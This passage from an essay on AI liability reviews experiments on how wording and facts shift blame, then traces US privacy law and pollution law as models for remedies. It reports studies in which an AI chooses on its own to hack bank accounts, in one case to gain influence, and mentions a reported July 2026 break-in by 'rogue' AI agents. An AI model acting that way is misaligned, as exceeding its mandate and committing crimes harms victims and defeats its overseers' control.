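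This result bears more directly on remedies than most, because participants had to decide on a payment. Tonković and colleagues repeated two of the studies in English and Croatian in *Preregistered direct replication of the linguistic frame effect on perceived blame* (2022). The English results matched the original, but the Croatian ones matched only in part, so FORRT's online atlas of replications lists the outcome as mixed in its entry *Subtle linguistic cues influence perceived blame and financial liability*.

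For AI, the equivalent choice is between "a chatbot gave dangerous advice" and "a company released a chatbot that gives dangerous advice." If the candle result carries over, the first wording should move blame from the company to the machine. That would matter in court, because nobody can collect damages from a chatbot. Air Canada has argued, unsuccessfully, that it was not responsible for what its chatbot told a customer.

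### Humanlike descriptions of AI

Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, tested the effect of wording on 122 students at the University of South Carolina. The students read about "Dr. A.I.", a language model whose dangerous home cure for a cold put several people in hospital and killed one. In one version, Dr. A.I. "made an error when it recommended" the cure. In the other, the company had designed Dr. A.I. to give advice, and the recommendation "was generated by" it. The students then rated how responsible the AI, the company and the patients were, out of 100.

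Average responsibility ratings barely differed between the two wordings. Students rated the company's responsibility at 72.1 when the AI was described as an agent and 69.3 when it was described as a tool, a small difference that ran against the prediction. They rated the AI's responsibility at 49.9 and 49.1. Petersen and Almor did find effects in regression models that included each student's experience with AI. In those models, agent wording lowered the company's responsibility, and it raised the AI's responsibility only among students with little experience.

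They reasonably argued that the averages are a poor guide because the ratings clustered at 0, 50 and 100, but the data don't support their conclusion that agent wording lowers blame on the company among all readers. When a model lets the effect of wording vary with experience, the main estimate of that effect normally applies to people at one level of experience. The sample was also small and inexperienced, with a median self-rating of 10 out of 100. The result is at most weak evidence that wording can reduce the blame placed on an AI company.

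Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test with 815 people in the United States, reported in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* Most of them read seven or eight pages of neutral articles about either language models or recommendation systems. Half of these readers got humanlike wording, such as a statement that nobody understands how models "think", while the other half got wording such as "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after, participants ranked the user, the developer and the AI by responsibility for harms in short scenarios. They also answered questions about losing control of AI, AI replacing workers, safety testing and AI's effect on society.

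Humanlike wording made little or no difference. Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors, which can measure support for no effect as well as for an effect. With the two technologies combined, the data favoured no effect on 12 of 13 measures, including all three on responsibility. The remaining measure, whether AI would match human teachers, was inconclusive. The experiment does not rule out effects that build up over years of exposure. Unlike Petersen and Almor, Hou and colleagues did not vary the wording of the accident itself.

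A further 97 people read articles warning of catastrophic risks and large-scale harm from AI. Afterwards, they had a much worse view of AI's effect on society and were less confident that testing can make AI safe. Their ranking of users and developers by responsibility hardly changed, and the results on loss of control were inconclusive.

The finding on society is solid because participants answered the same question twice. The finding on testing is weaker because the questions before and after were different and everyone got them in the same order. If it holds, advocates of before-harm rules who give frightening accounts of AI may increase concern while reducing faith in safety tests, one of the main remedies proposed.

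### Who made the decision

Apart from wording, how much people blame a company may depend on what its AI decided for itself. The five experiments in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, by Carro and Lagnado, varied the events in a story but kept the style of description constant. In each story, an AI system or a person hacks bank accounts. Nearly 700 participants in the UK and the US rated each party's blame and causal role from 0 to 100.

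When a user told the AI to make money by hacking bank accounts, participants gave the user a blame score of 87 and the AI 47. When the user asked only for money and the AI chose to hack, the user scored 50 and the AI 74. The scores were almost the same, 49 and 73, when the AI also chose the goal because it wanted more influence. So participants shifted blame to the AI once it chose the illegal method, and its choosing the goal as well made almost no difference. A person who chose to hack when an AI asked for money scored 94, which fits the tendency to blame humans more than AI for the same decision.

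Another experiment added the developer. In one version, the developer's own tests had shown that the AI could attack banks, and it released the AI anyway to beat its competitors. In the other, the developer never ran the tests. Participants held the developer highly responsible in both versions, and their ratings did not differ significantly. The blame score was 78 where the developer had ignored the results. Many courts would treat the first case as gross negligence and the second perhaps as ordinary negligence.

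Adding the developer lowered the blame on the user but left the blame on the AI largely unchanged. In Carro and Lagnado's experiment, a developer that had neglected safety was not blamed significantly less when the AI chose the crime itself. A company that calls its AI uncontrollable may therefore avoid less blame than it hopes. This issue will arise in California's lawsuit over the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents, in which the state rejects the "rogue" AI explanation.

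One result comes closer to showing an effect of description. When the story divided the AI into a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out, the user who had asked only for money was rated 28 for blame, compared with 50 when the story described a single system. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people spread responsibility among all the parties in a story. But they recruited the two groups for separate experiments, so differences between the participants may explain some of the gap.

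None of the five experiments asked about remedies. A person who rates an AI's blame at 74 may still want its maker to pay, just as parents pay when their child breaks a window.

### What judges do

In *Judging Autonomous Vehicles*, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2022) surveyed 967 sitting judges, rather than students or online volunteers, at conferences in the United States and Canada. The judges read about a taxi that hit a pedestrian after glare from a mirrored building confused either the human driver or the sensors of a self-driving car. They also read that both kinds of car had similar accident rates.

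In one experiment, 531 judges divided the fault between the taxi and a pedestrian who had been jaywalking and looking at her phone. They assigned the taxi an average of 52% of the fault when it drove itself and 43% when a person drove. Under the rules in their states, a pedestrian who is more than half at fault recovers nothing. When the taxi drove itself, 67% of judges assigned it at least half the fault, which would let her recover some money, compared with 51% when a person drove. The difference was therefore 9 points in average fault but 16 points in the share of judges whose decision would give her any money.

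Some judges read a version that named the human driver. They assigned 39% of the fault to Brad, 43% to DeShawn and 47% to Bonnie. The judges' treatment of Bonnie did not differ significantly from their treatment of the self-driving car, and significantly more judges assigned at least half the fault to Bonnie than to Brad. The name alone therefore changed judges' decisions, apparently because it indicated that the driver was a woman.

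In the other experiment, the taxi company had accepted full liability and 436 judges only had to set damages for pain and suffering. The average award was $330,000 for the self-driving car and $256,000 for the human driver. The median was $100,000 in both groups, so the difference in averages came mostly from the extremes. Only 6% of judges awarded nothing against the self-driving car, compared with 13% against the human driver. Nearly a quarter of the judges gave no figure, many because they wanted more information. Republican judges accounted for most of the difference in averages, awarding $365,000 against the self-driving car and $172,000 against the human driver. Democratic judges awarded $430,000 and $409,000.

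Rachlinski and Wistrich call this bias. That label seems fair for the damages, because an injury hurts as much whether a person or a machine was driving, but it fits fault less clearly. A judge might reasonably expect more of a machine, or think that engineers who failed to plan for glare had more time to prevent the accident than a dazzled driver. Rachlinski and Wistrich acknowledge this, and they note that a real trial would give the company a chance to defend its technology.

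The experiments changed who was driving, a fact about the accident rather than the way it was described. They show that judges respond to the involvement of AI, but not whether judges would respond to the word "beast".

### From the laboratory to courts and legislatures

Across these experiments, changing the facts affected people's judgments more than changing the wording. Changing who chose to hack a bank shifted blame by 25 points or more, while changing a metaphor shifted policy choices by about 4 to 8 points in the later tests, and humanlike verbs had almost no effect. The effect of grammar that names a culprit falls somewhere in between. The evidence for it is good in English for household accidents but poor so far for AI. Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024), in a review that Thibodeau co-wrote, note the appeal of "fantastical stories about the manipulative powers of language".

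This suggests that a label such as "theft" or "pollution" has little effect by itself. But a harm category also determines which facts matter, as Florida's ten counts illustrate. If people respond strongly to facts, a category could influence them through the questions it raises, even if its name does little. None of these experiments tested that. Each changed either the facts or only the wording, and none described the same AI harm as theft to some people and as pollution to others and then asked both groups to choose a remedy. The AI experiments with members of the public measured blame and opinion, but did not offer a choice between compensation, an injunction and a permit system.

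Wording could affect jurors less than it affected these participants, because jurors hear lawyers for both sides, who will choose opposite words, and discuss the case before deciding. It could also affect them more, because a plaintiff's lawyer can repeat one description for weeks, whereas most of these experiments lasted a single sitting.

A South Korean trial, *Understanding Attitudes toward Autonomous Vehicle in Tort Liability*, comes closest to testing legal language. Its 6,200 participants divided responsibility and set payments for traffic accidents involving human drivers or self-driving cars. One group of 4,200 read about plaintiffs, defendants and comparative negligence, and the other 2,000 participants read about the same accidents in everyday words. The researchers marked the trial as completed in March 2026. Its results may show whether treating an accident as a legal matter changes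 what people think the victim should get, but they will call for some caution because the researchers recruited the everyday-language group separately, and only the legal-language group watched a video about civil litigation or the purpose of liability law.

None of these experiments involved legislators. Legislators have advisers, party positions and lobbyists who explain the alternatives, so a single metaphor should matter less to them than to the public. But a 5-point shift among voters could affect a bill in a close contest, and a legislator may adopt a frame without being persuaded by it, because it helps build a coalition. The histories of actual statutes are better evidence of that kind of influence than questionnaires are.

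## Privacy law, from intrusion to broken promises

American privacy law is a useful case history because lawyers have changed the category of the wrong while the complaint has stayed much the same: someone has collected or spread information about a person without permission. In 1890 two lawyers classified this as a personal injury. By 2000 the usual wrong was a company's broken promise. Scholars have since proposed treating privacy violations as a property issue or a kind of pollution.

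### An injury to the person

In the late nineteenth century, cameras became fast enough to photograph people who had not agreed to pose, and newspapers were printing a great deal of gossip. In *The Right to Privacy* (1890), two Boston lawyers, Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis, looked for an existing legal principle that would cover both. They rejected defamation law because it protected reputation and so could not help someone whose private life a newspaper had described accurately. Contract law had worked while photographers needed their subjects to sit for them. In 1888, for example, an English judge stopped a photographer from selling copies of a customer's portrait, partly because doing so broke an implied term of their agreement. Warren and Brandeis rejected contract law too, because a stranger with a fast camera had no agreement with the person photographed.

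Property was harder to dismiss, because judges had often relied on it to stop people publishing private letters. Warren and Brandeis imagined a man whose diary records that he and his wife dined separately one day. The law would stop others from publishing either the diary or the fact, though nobody owns such a fact as a literary work. Warren and Brandeis also noted that one court, taking the property theory literally, had refused to protect letters because the letters had no literary value. They concluded that judges were really protecting an "inviolate personality", and that invading it was a tort, a civil wrong against a person, like assault.

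Warren and Brandeis took their remedies for invasion of privacy from neighbouring torts. The victim could sue for damages, including for hurt feelings alone, and get an injunction in "perhaps a very limited class of cases". Criminal penalties would need new legislation. The right they proposed did not cover matters of public interest or, in most cases, spoken gossip, and it ended once the person published the facts or consented to their publication.

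Seventy years later the legal scholar William Prosser reviewed the case law and concluded that invasion of privacy was four separate torts. Salem Press, a reference publisher, lists them as intrusion, publication of private information, "false light" publicity, and appropriation of someone's name or likeness. Each has its own test. For publication of private information, for example, the plaintiff must show that the disclosure was widespread, that a reasonable person would find it highly offensive, and that the information is of no legitimate public concern.

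These tests suited newspapers much better than databases. *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* (Solove and Hartzog, 2014) describes an Illinois suit by American Express cardholders whose names the company had sold to merchants. The court rejected their appropriation claim in 1995, reasoning that the sale had not deprived any cardholder of value that their individual name possessed. An Ohio court had already rejected a similar claim over magazine subscription lists. The publication tort did not help either, since a company that quietly builds a profile of someone publishes nothing. In 2010, *Prosser's Mixed Legacy* (Richards and Solove) reported a "chorus of opinion" that the privacy torts had been ineffective, particularly against the growing collection and use of personal information.

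### A broken promise

Commercial websites of the 1990s collected data that almost no US statute covered. The industry wanted to regulate itself and adopted *notice and consent*, also called notice and choice. A company posts a privacy policy describing what it does with personal data, gives users some choice, usually a way to opt out, and treats those who do nothing as having agreed. The ideas of notice and consent both came from principles that the US health department had published in 1973. In 1998 only 2% of websites had any privacy notice, but by 2001 nearly all the most popular commercial sites did. This was partly because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, had threatened to ask Congress for legislation.

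Privacy policies look like contracts, and a few people sued on that basis. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, several airlines gave passenger records to the US government, and passengers claimed that this broke the airlines' published policies. All of them lost, mainly because they could not show damages. One judge added that broad statements of company policy do not generally create a contract, and that the passengers had not claimed to have read the policy in question.

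The FTC had an easier task. Since 1938 its governing statute has prohibited "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". The test for deception resembles the one in Florida's consumer statute, and the agency does not have to find a victim who lost money. In the simplest cases it only had to compare a company's policy with its conduct. The online retailer Toysmart had promised never to sell its customers' information, then tried to sell it in bankruptcy. The drug company Eli Lilly had promised confidentiality to users of its Prozac website, then sent an email that exposed personal information about 669 of them. Solove and Hartzog examined 154 of the agency's privacy complaints and found that 87 clearly alleged deception and 46 clearly alleged unfairness.

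Nearly every case ended in a settlement in which the company admitted nothing and agreed to an order forbidding it to repeat the conduct. It might also have to delete data, set up a privacy programme, and hire an outside professional to assess that programme every two years. In 86 of the 154 cases, parts of the order lasted 20 years. Payments were rare and often tiny, because the FTC cannot generally fine a company for a first deceptive act. Gateway Learning, which makes educational products, gave up $4,608. In 2021 the Supreme Court further weakened the agency by ruling, in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*, that it could not use its usual route through the federal courts to recover money for consumers. Consumers cannot sue under the statute.

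The switch from injury to deception therefore made a privacy wrong much easier to prove, but victims no longer brought the case or received the money. Where no specific statute applied, the FTC could act only against companies that broke their promises, so a careless company with a generous privacy policy perversely faced more legal risk than an intrusive company with no policy.

Solove and Hartzog argue that this criticism has become outdated. The FTC began to infer promises from a product's settings and to treat some designs as unfair in themselves. It required the company behind FrostWire, a file-sharing program, to repair default settings that had made users' files public. Solove and Hartzog compare the settlements to common law, the rules that judges build up case by case, because privacy lawyers study each order and advise clients accordingly. This account of the orders' influence is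 plausible, though the evidence comes largely from former FTC officials and practising privacy lawyers, who know the subject but also have a professional interest in thinking the orders matter. The larger weakness is that judges had hardly tested these rules, since only one of more than 170 complaints had led to a judicial opinion.

### The Facebook order

The FTC's biggest privacy case began with a 2012 order that prohibited Facebook from misrepresenting its privacy controls. In 2018 news reports revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had obtained data on millions of Facebook users through a personality quiz that most of them had never taken. Facebook had let app developers collect information about the friends of people who used their apps, even when those friends had chosen stricter settings.

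The FTC described the wrong mainly as deception, though many people would describe it as the collection itself. One of its allegations concerned a sentence on Facebook's main privacy page warning that friends' apps could receive a user's information (FTC, 2019). Facebook removed the sentence four months after the 2012 order became final and went on sharing the data.

Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, then the largest penalty any company had faced over consumer privacy. The agency could demand a penalty because Facebook had breached an existing order. Facebook also accepted new rules for 20 years. It had to create an independent privacy committee on its board and review the privacy risks of every new product before launch. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had to certify compliance every quarter and was personally liable for false statements. Facebook could no longer target advertisements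 using phone numbers that people had supplied for security. The order put no general limit on how much data Facebook could collect.

The commissioners approved the settlement by three to two. Chopra's (2019) *Dissenting Statement* objected that Facebook could still decide for itself how much information to harvest, "as long as it creates a paper trail". He blamed the company's advertising business, which earns more as it learns more about each user. He also noted that an outside assessor, PricewaterhouseCoopers, had been reviewing Facebook's privacy programme while the violations took place. This is a serious objection to audits as a remedy.

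The majority's *Statement of Chairman Joe Simons* (Simons, Phillips and Wilson, 2019) replied that the penalty, about 9% of Facebook's 2018 revenue and 23% of its profit, was far more than a judge would have awarded. It added that a judge would have limited any injunction to the deceptions the agency had proved and closely related conduct. It also said that the FTC enforces the law and is "not a regulator", so limits on collecting data were a matter for Congress.

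The majority was probably right about what a judge would do, but Chopra had identified another route. The FTC could have reopened the 2012 order under its own procedures and added limits on collecting and using data. Facebook could then have appealed, and nobody knows whether the limits would have survived. In any case, the FTC had charged mainly that Facebook misled people, and Facebook could have been more candid and still collected nearly everything.

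### Proof of concrete harm

People who wanted compensation had to sue under another law, and in federal court they needed a concrete injury. *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) shows how demanding that requirement can be. TransUnion, a credit reporting company, sold a service that flagged consumers whose names matched those on a US Treasury list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. The service compared only first and last names. A car dealer refused to sell to Sergio Ramirez after seeing an alert on him, and he sued on behalf of 8,185 people with alerts in their files. A jury awarded them $60 million, according to the law firm Taft's summary, *"No Concrete Harm, No Standing" To Sue in Federal Court*.

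The Supreme Court ruled five to four that most of the 8,185 people with alerts on their TransUnion credit files could not sue for damages. TransUnion had sent 1,853 people's alerts to outside businesses, which the Court found resembled defamation, a harm that courts have long recognised. It had shared the other 6,332 people's alerts with no one (Alston & Bird, 2021). Justice Brett Kavanaugh compared their position to that of someone whose enemy writes a defamatory letter and leaves it in a desk drawer. Congress had given consumers a right to sue over careless credit files, but the Court held that "an injury in law is not an injury in fact" (official summary, reproduced by the law firm Severson & Werson), so a breach of that right was not enough.

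A new kind of privacy harm therefore has a better chance in federal court if it resembles an old one. The Court also said that a sufficiently imminent and substantial risk of future harm can support a request for an injunction, but that a risk that never materialises does not by itself justify damages.

Justice Clarence Thomas observed in dissent that state courts, which the federal rule does not bind, could still hear such cases. Illinois courts were already hearing them under the state's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, which requires private companies to give written notice and get written permission before they collect fingerprints, face scans and similar identifiers. A person can claim $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one without calculating any loss. In 2019 the Illinois Supreme Court allowed a mother to sue Six Flags, an amusement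 park company, for taking her 14-year-old son's thumbprint without the required permission, and she did not have to show that any further harm had resulted.

Facebook's face recognition feature, which suggested names for people in photographs, led to different remedies under the two systems. In its deception case, the FTC alleged that Facebook had misled users about whether the feature was switched on, and the 2019 order required clear notice and consent before certain new uses. Illinois users sued Facebook for collecting their face scans without written permission. A federal appeals court found that injury concrete enough for the suit to proceed, and Facebook settled with the users for $650 million.

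Fixed sums can also produce absurdly large totals. In a 2023 case against the restaurant chain White Castle, whose employees scanned their fingerprints to see their payslips, the Illinois Supreme Court held that every scan was a separate violation. The company estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion. Illinois legislators changed the law the following year so that each person could recover only once for repeated scans.

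### Personal data as property

If personal data belongs to the person it describes, taking it without permission looks like theft, and the owner should be able to refuse, name a price or demand it back. The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig made an influential argument for this right in 1999. He reasoned that a property rule makes a company negotiate before taking data, whereas ordinary liability lets it take the data first and pay later. In *Rule by Data*, Pistor (2020) recalls the economic theory behind such proposals, Ronald Coase's argument that markets depend on how the law allocates property rights. The idea appeals to people with different politics. In 2019, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, called for a "data dividend" to share the profits from personal data with the public. The same year, the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute published Berg and Davidson's *Selling Your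 Data Without Selling Your Soul* (2019), which starts from the growing economic value of personal data and favours giving individuals more control over it.

The main difficulty is that one person's data is worth little money. The American Express case failed because one cardholder's name was worth almost nothing by itself, and Solove and Hartzog cite later rulings against Facebook and LinkedIn users who argued that their data had value. Facebook's revenue in 2018 was $55.8 billion, from about 2.3 billion monthly users. If it had paid all of that to its users, the average user would have received about $24 for the year. American users would have received more, because advertisers pay more to reach them, but still too little to change their minds about privacy.

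Pamela Samuelson, another legal scholar, raised a different objection in 2000. A buyer of property can normally resell it, but someone who shares a medical history with one company usually doesn't want it passed on. Much personal data, such as an address book or a DNA test, also describes several people at once, so it is unclear who would own it. A market in data would probably run on the same take-it-or-leave-it terms that people now accept without reading. Property rights might then change little beyond letting companies say they had paid for the data.

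### Data use as pollution

Describing data use as pollution shifts attention to people outside the transaction. Dennis Hirsch developed the comparison in *Protecting the Inner Environment* (2006), which argued that the information economy damages privacy much as the smokestack economy damaged the environment, and that privacy regulators could adapt strategies from environmental law.

Froomkin (2015), in *Regulating Mass Surveillance as Privacy Pollution*, applied the idea to cameras and sensors in public places, where nobody asks passers-by for consent. He proposed "privacy impact notices" modelled on environmental impact statements, which developers of large projects prepare before building. In *New Privacy Paper* (2014), a blog post about the draft, he described such data collection as an externality, a cost that falls on someone other than the person causing it. He also blamed a lack of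 information, which explains why he chose disclosure as the remedy. It should help if the public doesn't know what is being collected.

Omri Ben-Shahar's *Data Pollution* (2018) went furthest, arguing that privacy law concentrates on harm to the person who hands over the data and neglects harm to everyone else. People who took the personality quiz, for example, exposed their friends' data and gave political consultants material for influencing an election. Ben-Shahar argued that lawsuits, contracts and disclosure rules had not stopped industrial pollution and would fail to stop data pollution for similar reasons. A contract can satisfy both the user and the company and still harm a third person.

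He considered three replacements. Regulators could restrict how much data companies collect, as permits restrict emissions. They could tax collection, with higher rates for sensitive data or data that a service does not need. Or they could make companies pay for data leaks according to the expected harm, without waiting for each victim to prove a loss. Compulsory insurance would support the last option, because insurers would charge careless companies more. A tax or a fine would solve the problem in *TransUnion*, because a regulator can collect it without an injured plaintiff.

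A post on the technology policy blog Wetmachine calls the data tax "a push in the right direction" but says that a tax alone probably wouldn't make companies change their business models. Ron Kim, a New York state legislator quoted by the American Institute for Economic Research, feared that taxing data would mean "validating the extractive and abusive practice", because technology companies would happily pay to continue. The institute doubts that governments want to reduce collection, since their own investigators obtain data from the same companies. Parsons (2025), in *Defining the goal of a data tax*, separates two purposes that advocates can confuse: discouraging collection and raising revenue. A tax that discourages collection will raise less money, so a government that comes to depend on the revenue has a reason to keep the rate low.

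Measuring harm seems to be the deepest problem. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, but the same health records can help researchers find a cure or help an insurer avoid sick people. A tax on the volume of data would treat those uses alike, while a tax on harm would require officials to estimate it for each use. Limits on data use also face a constitutional obstacle in the United States. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down on free speech grounds a Vermont law restricting the sale of doctors' prescription records and their use in marketing.

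Froomkin's more modest proposal is also weaker, because a company could publish an alarming notice and go ahead anyway. Something close to it has nevertheless become law. Since 2018, the European Union has required companies to assess high-risk uses of personal data in advance, and several US states have similar rules. Companies generally don't have to publish these assessments, which removes the public scrutiny Froomkin wanted.

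### What notice and consent left unprotected

Notice and consent protects people best when they deal directly with a company, understand what it wants and can go elsewhere. It does little for the friends of the quiz-takers or for pedestrians on camera, whom nobody asked. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *How (Not) to Write a Privacy Law* identifies problems even when companies do ask: the choices are too complicated to understand and too easy to manipulate, many proposed rights do not clearly cover what a company infers from someone's behaviour, and it is unclear what withdrawing consent means after a company has trained a machine-learning model on the data. The last problem is now central to AI, and the FTC has in some cases responded by ordering companies to delete the models.

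The case for notice and consent is stronger than these failures suggest. In 1999 the FTC told Congress that self-regulation was the "least intrusive and most efficient means" of ensuring fair practices online. People differ in how much privacy they want, and a uniform limit would prevent some from making exchanges they are happy with. Officials writing detailed rules in 1999 would also have had to guess how websites would change.

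The best argument, though, is that little else was politically possible. Congress had passed no general privacy law, the privacy torts did not fit, and contract claims kept failing. Once companies had published promises, the FTC had something to enforce, and over two decades it extended that authority into requirements for security and product design. The agency could seldom impose fines and could not write general privacy rules, so it could hardly have done much better without a new statute.

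That defence justifies the FTC's strategy more than it justifies consent as a test. Illinois kept consent as its test and got a very different result, because a company there must ask in writing before it collects a fingerprint and owes the person money if it does not. The Illinois rule works partly because a fingerprint belongs to one identifiable person the company can ask. A similar rule would not work when a company's data helps someone manipulate an election, because nobody can sign a release for everyone affected.

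## Pollution law, from lawsuits to permits

People who compare data collection to pollution usually have the modern system in mind, in which a factory needs a permit and an agency checks its emissions. But for most of US history, pollution was treated as a dispute between neighbours, and the usual way to stop it was to sue for *private nuisance*, an unreasonable interference with someone's use of their own land. Congress built most of the present system between 1969 and 1980, after such lawsuits had failed in several ways.

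### The cement plant near Albany

New York's old nuisance rule strongly favoured the polluter's neighbour. In *Whalen v. Union Bag & Paper* (1913), a pulp mill that had cost more than $1 million polluted a stream beside a farm, and the farmer lost about $100 a year. The state's highest court ordered the mill to stop polluting, holding that the difference in cost was no reason to refuse an injunction.

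The New York Court of Appeals abandoned its *Whalen* rule in *Boomer v Atlantic Cement Co* (1970). Atlantic Cement had opened a large plant near Albany in 1962, and its dirt, smoke and vibration damaged nearby land. The trial judge found a nuisance and put the permanent damage to the seven plaintiffs at $185,000. The company had invested more than $45 million in the plant and employed over 300 people. Under *Whalen* the plant would have had to close at once, which none of the judges wanted.

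The majority considered giving Atlantic Cement 18 months to fix the problem but decided against it for two reasons. Better dust control would depend on research by the whole cement industry, which one company could not hurry, and the threat of closure would push the company to pay the neighbours to settle. The majority instead chose an injunction that would end as soon as the company paid permanent damages. After that, neither the plaintiffs nor anyone who bought their land could claim for the same pollution again.

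Judge Francis Bergan, who wrote the opinion, considered air pollution important but thought that controlling it would take technical research, heavy public spending and interstate rules. He thought a court should not attempt this "as a by-product of private litigation". The judgment left public health agencies free to bring their own cases.

Judge Matthew Jasen objected that the majority was "licensing a continuing wrong". He argued that once the company had paid, it would have no reason to reduce its dust, which harmed the public as well as the plaintiffs. He preferred the 18-month deadline. The majority replied that the risk of paying damages would encourage cement companies to look for cleaner methods. Jasen was right about this plant, since the payment was final and the company would owe nothing for further dust. The majority's argument applies better to companies planning new plants,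 but $185,000 was about 0.4% of what Atlantic Cement had invested, so the incentive was small.

### Why lawsuits failed against many sources

*Boomer* was easy to prove because it involved one plant, a few neighbours and visible dust. Proof is much harder when the polluter and victim are far apart. In 1900 Chicago began sending its sewage down a canal towards the Mississippi, and Missouri sued, alleging that the sewage was spreading typhoid in St Louis. The US Supreme Court let the suit go ahead in 1901 but ruled against Missouri in 1906. Experts disagreed about whether typhoid bacteria could survive a journey of more than 350 miles, and towns in Missouri were putting their own sewage into the same rivers. Georgia did better against copper smelters just across the border in Tennessee, because there were only two companies to blame for the fumes killing its trees.

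City smog had no single identifiable source. In *Diamond v. General Motors* (1971), a Los Angeles lawyer sued 293 companies and public bodies on behalf of more than seven million county residents. A California appeals court upheld the dismissal of the case because he was in effect asking a judge to write air pollution policy for the region. Even at trial, no resident could have shown whose pollution they had breathed.

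Victims also had practical reasons not to sue. A resident whose washing turned grey or whose cough got a little worse had lost too little to justify paying a lawyer. Lung disease could take decades to appear, by which time the deadline for suing might have passed or the factory might have closed. The defendant could also blame cigarettes or the victim's job.

A sudden disaster removed only some of these obstacles. In October 1948 still air trapped the fumes of a zinc works and a steel mill over Donora, Pennsylvania. Twenty people died within days and thousands fell ill. The owner, a subsidiary of US Steel, blamed the weather and called the event an act of God, which in Deborah Stone's scheme is an accidental cause. The victims sued for several million dollars and settled in 1951 for about $235,000, and the company admitted no fault.

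### What three statutes accepted as proof

Congress responded with several statutes, three of which addressed different weaknesses of lawsuits. None requires proof that a particular polluter made a particular person ill.

| Law | Weakness of lawsuits | Evidence that replaced individual causation | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Environmental Policy Act (1969) | Judges acted after construction | A forecast of a project's effects | Publication, or a new study if the first is inadequate |
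| Clean Air Act (1970) | Smoke from many sources mixed | Danger to the public from a pollutant, then a breach of a plant's limit | Emission limits and penalties |
| Superfund law (1980) | Old waste came from many companies, some of them gone | A company's connection to a contaminated site | Clean-up, or payment for it |

**Impact statements.** The judges refused to close Atlantic Cement's plant largely because the company had already spent $45 million on it. The National Environmental Policy Act requires a federal agency to publish a detailed statement of a major project's environmental effects, and of the alternatives, before undertaking or approving it. Opponents can sue if the agency left something important out. They don't have to prove that anyone will be harmed, but the most they usually win is a better study, after which the agency can approve the same project.

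The statements became long and slow to complete. The Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that oversees them, found that those completed between 2010 and 2018 took four and a half years on average, and that final statements from 2013 to 2017 averaged 661 pages. Defenders of the law reply that few projects need one. In 2014 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported an estimate that full statements made up less than 1% of reviews, while about 95% of projects qualified for a quick exemption. The average also overstates the delay the law causes, because large projects wait for money and other approvals during the same years. In 2023 Congress set limits of two years and, for most statements, 150 pages. In 2025 the Supreme Court told judges to defer more to agencies about what a statement must cover.

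This record adds a second objection to Froomkin's privacy impact notices, since a duty to study and publish can add years to a project.

The Clean Air Act of 1970 relies on evidence about populations. For common pollutants such as sulphur dioxide, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets a maximum concentration in outdoor air that protects public health with a margin of safety, and states plan how to meet it. The agency also sets emission standards for types of plant. The U.S. Supreme Court's *American Electric Power Co., Inc., et al. v. Connecticut et al* (2011) explains that the agency sets these standards once its administrator judges that a type of plant contributes significantly to pollution that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare". When setting these standards, the agency must also consider the cost of the reductions.

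Congress adopted the words "may reasonably be anticipated" in 1977, after a dispute over lead in petrol. The manufacturers had argued that the EPA could not restrict lead without proof that exhaust fumes had already harmed people. In *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976), a federal appeals court ruled against them by five votes to four, reasoning that an agency that waits for certainty can only react to harm, not prevent it. The EPA also does not have to prove that a plant made anyone ill when it enforces a limit. It only has to show that the plant exceeded the limit, and can then impose penalties or sue. If officials do nothing, "any person" may bring an enforcement suit in federal court.

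Congress required construction permits for large new sources of air pollution in 1977. In 1990 it added operating permits, which collect all of a plant's limits and monitoring duties in one document. Water law has been stricter since 1972, when Congress banned every discharge from a pipe or similar source unless the polluter had a permit. The U.S. Supreme Court noted that Congress could hardly do the same for carbon dioxide, since people emit it by breathing. A "permit system" can therefore make an activity illegal until an official approves it, or leave it legal until an official sets a limit. Much of the argument over AI licensing bills is about which of these rules to adopt.

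The Clean Air Act has the best record of the three laws. By the EPA's count, combined emissions of six common pollutants fell by 78% between 1970 and 2023, while the economy grew several times over. In 2011 the agency estimated that in 2020 the 1990 amendments would cost about $65 billion and bring about $2 trillion in benefits. Critics note that the EPA was assessing its own programme, and that most of the benefit depends on how many early deaths fine particles cause and what value economists put on each. These objections are fair, but even if the agency had overstated the benefits tenfold, they would still be about three times the costs.

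A more serious criticism is that the process is slow. The 1970 Act required the EPA to identify especially toxic pollutants one at a time, and in 20 years the agency set standards for only seven. In 1990 Congress instead listed 189 substances itself and told the agency to base limits on what the cleanest plants were achieving. Congress had also exempted many old power plants from the strictest standards until their owners modified them, which gave the owners a reason to keep them running.

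Between 1942 and 1953, the Hooker chemical company buried some 20,000 tons of waste at Love Canal, in Niagara Falls, New York. It then sold the land to the local school board for one dollar. Chemicals later seeped into homes, and in 1978 the state declared a health emergency. Congress passed the Superfund law in 1980. The law makes four groups pay to clean up a contaminated site: the present owner, the owners at the time of the dumping, the companies that sent the waste, and some of those that transported it.

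The liability is strict and retroactive, so it reaches even dumping that was legal at the time. It is also usually "joint and several", meaning that the government can collect the whole cost from any one of the companies. The EPA needs to show that hazardous substances have escaped or may escape, that cleaning up costs money, and that the defendant belongs to one of the four groups. It does not have to match a company's barrels to the chemicals in the groundwater. However, Superfund does not compensate people for illness, so families at Love Canal who wanted damages still had to sue and prove causation.

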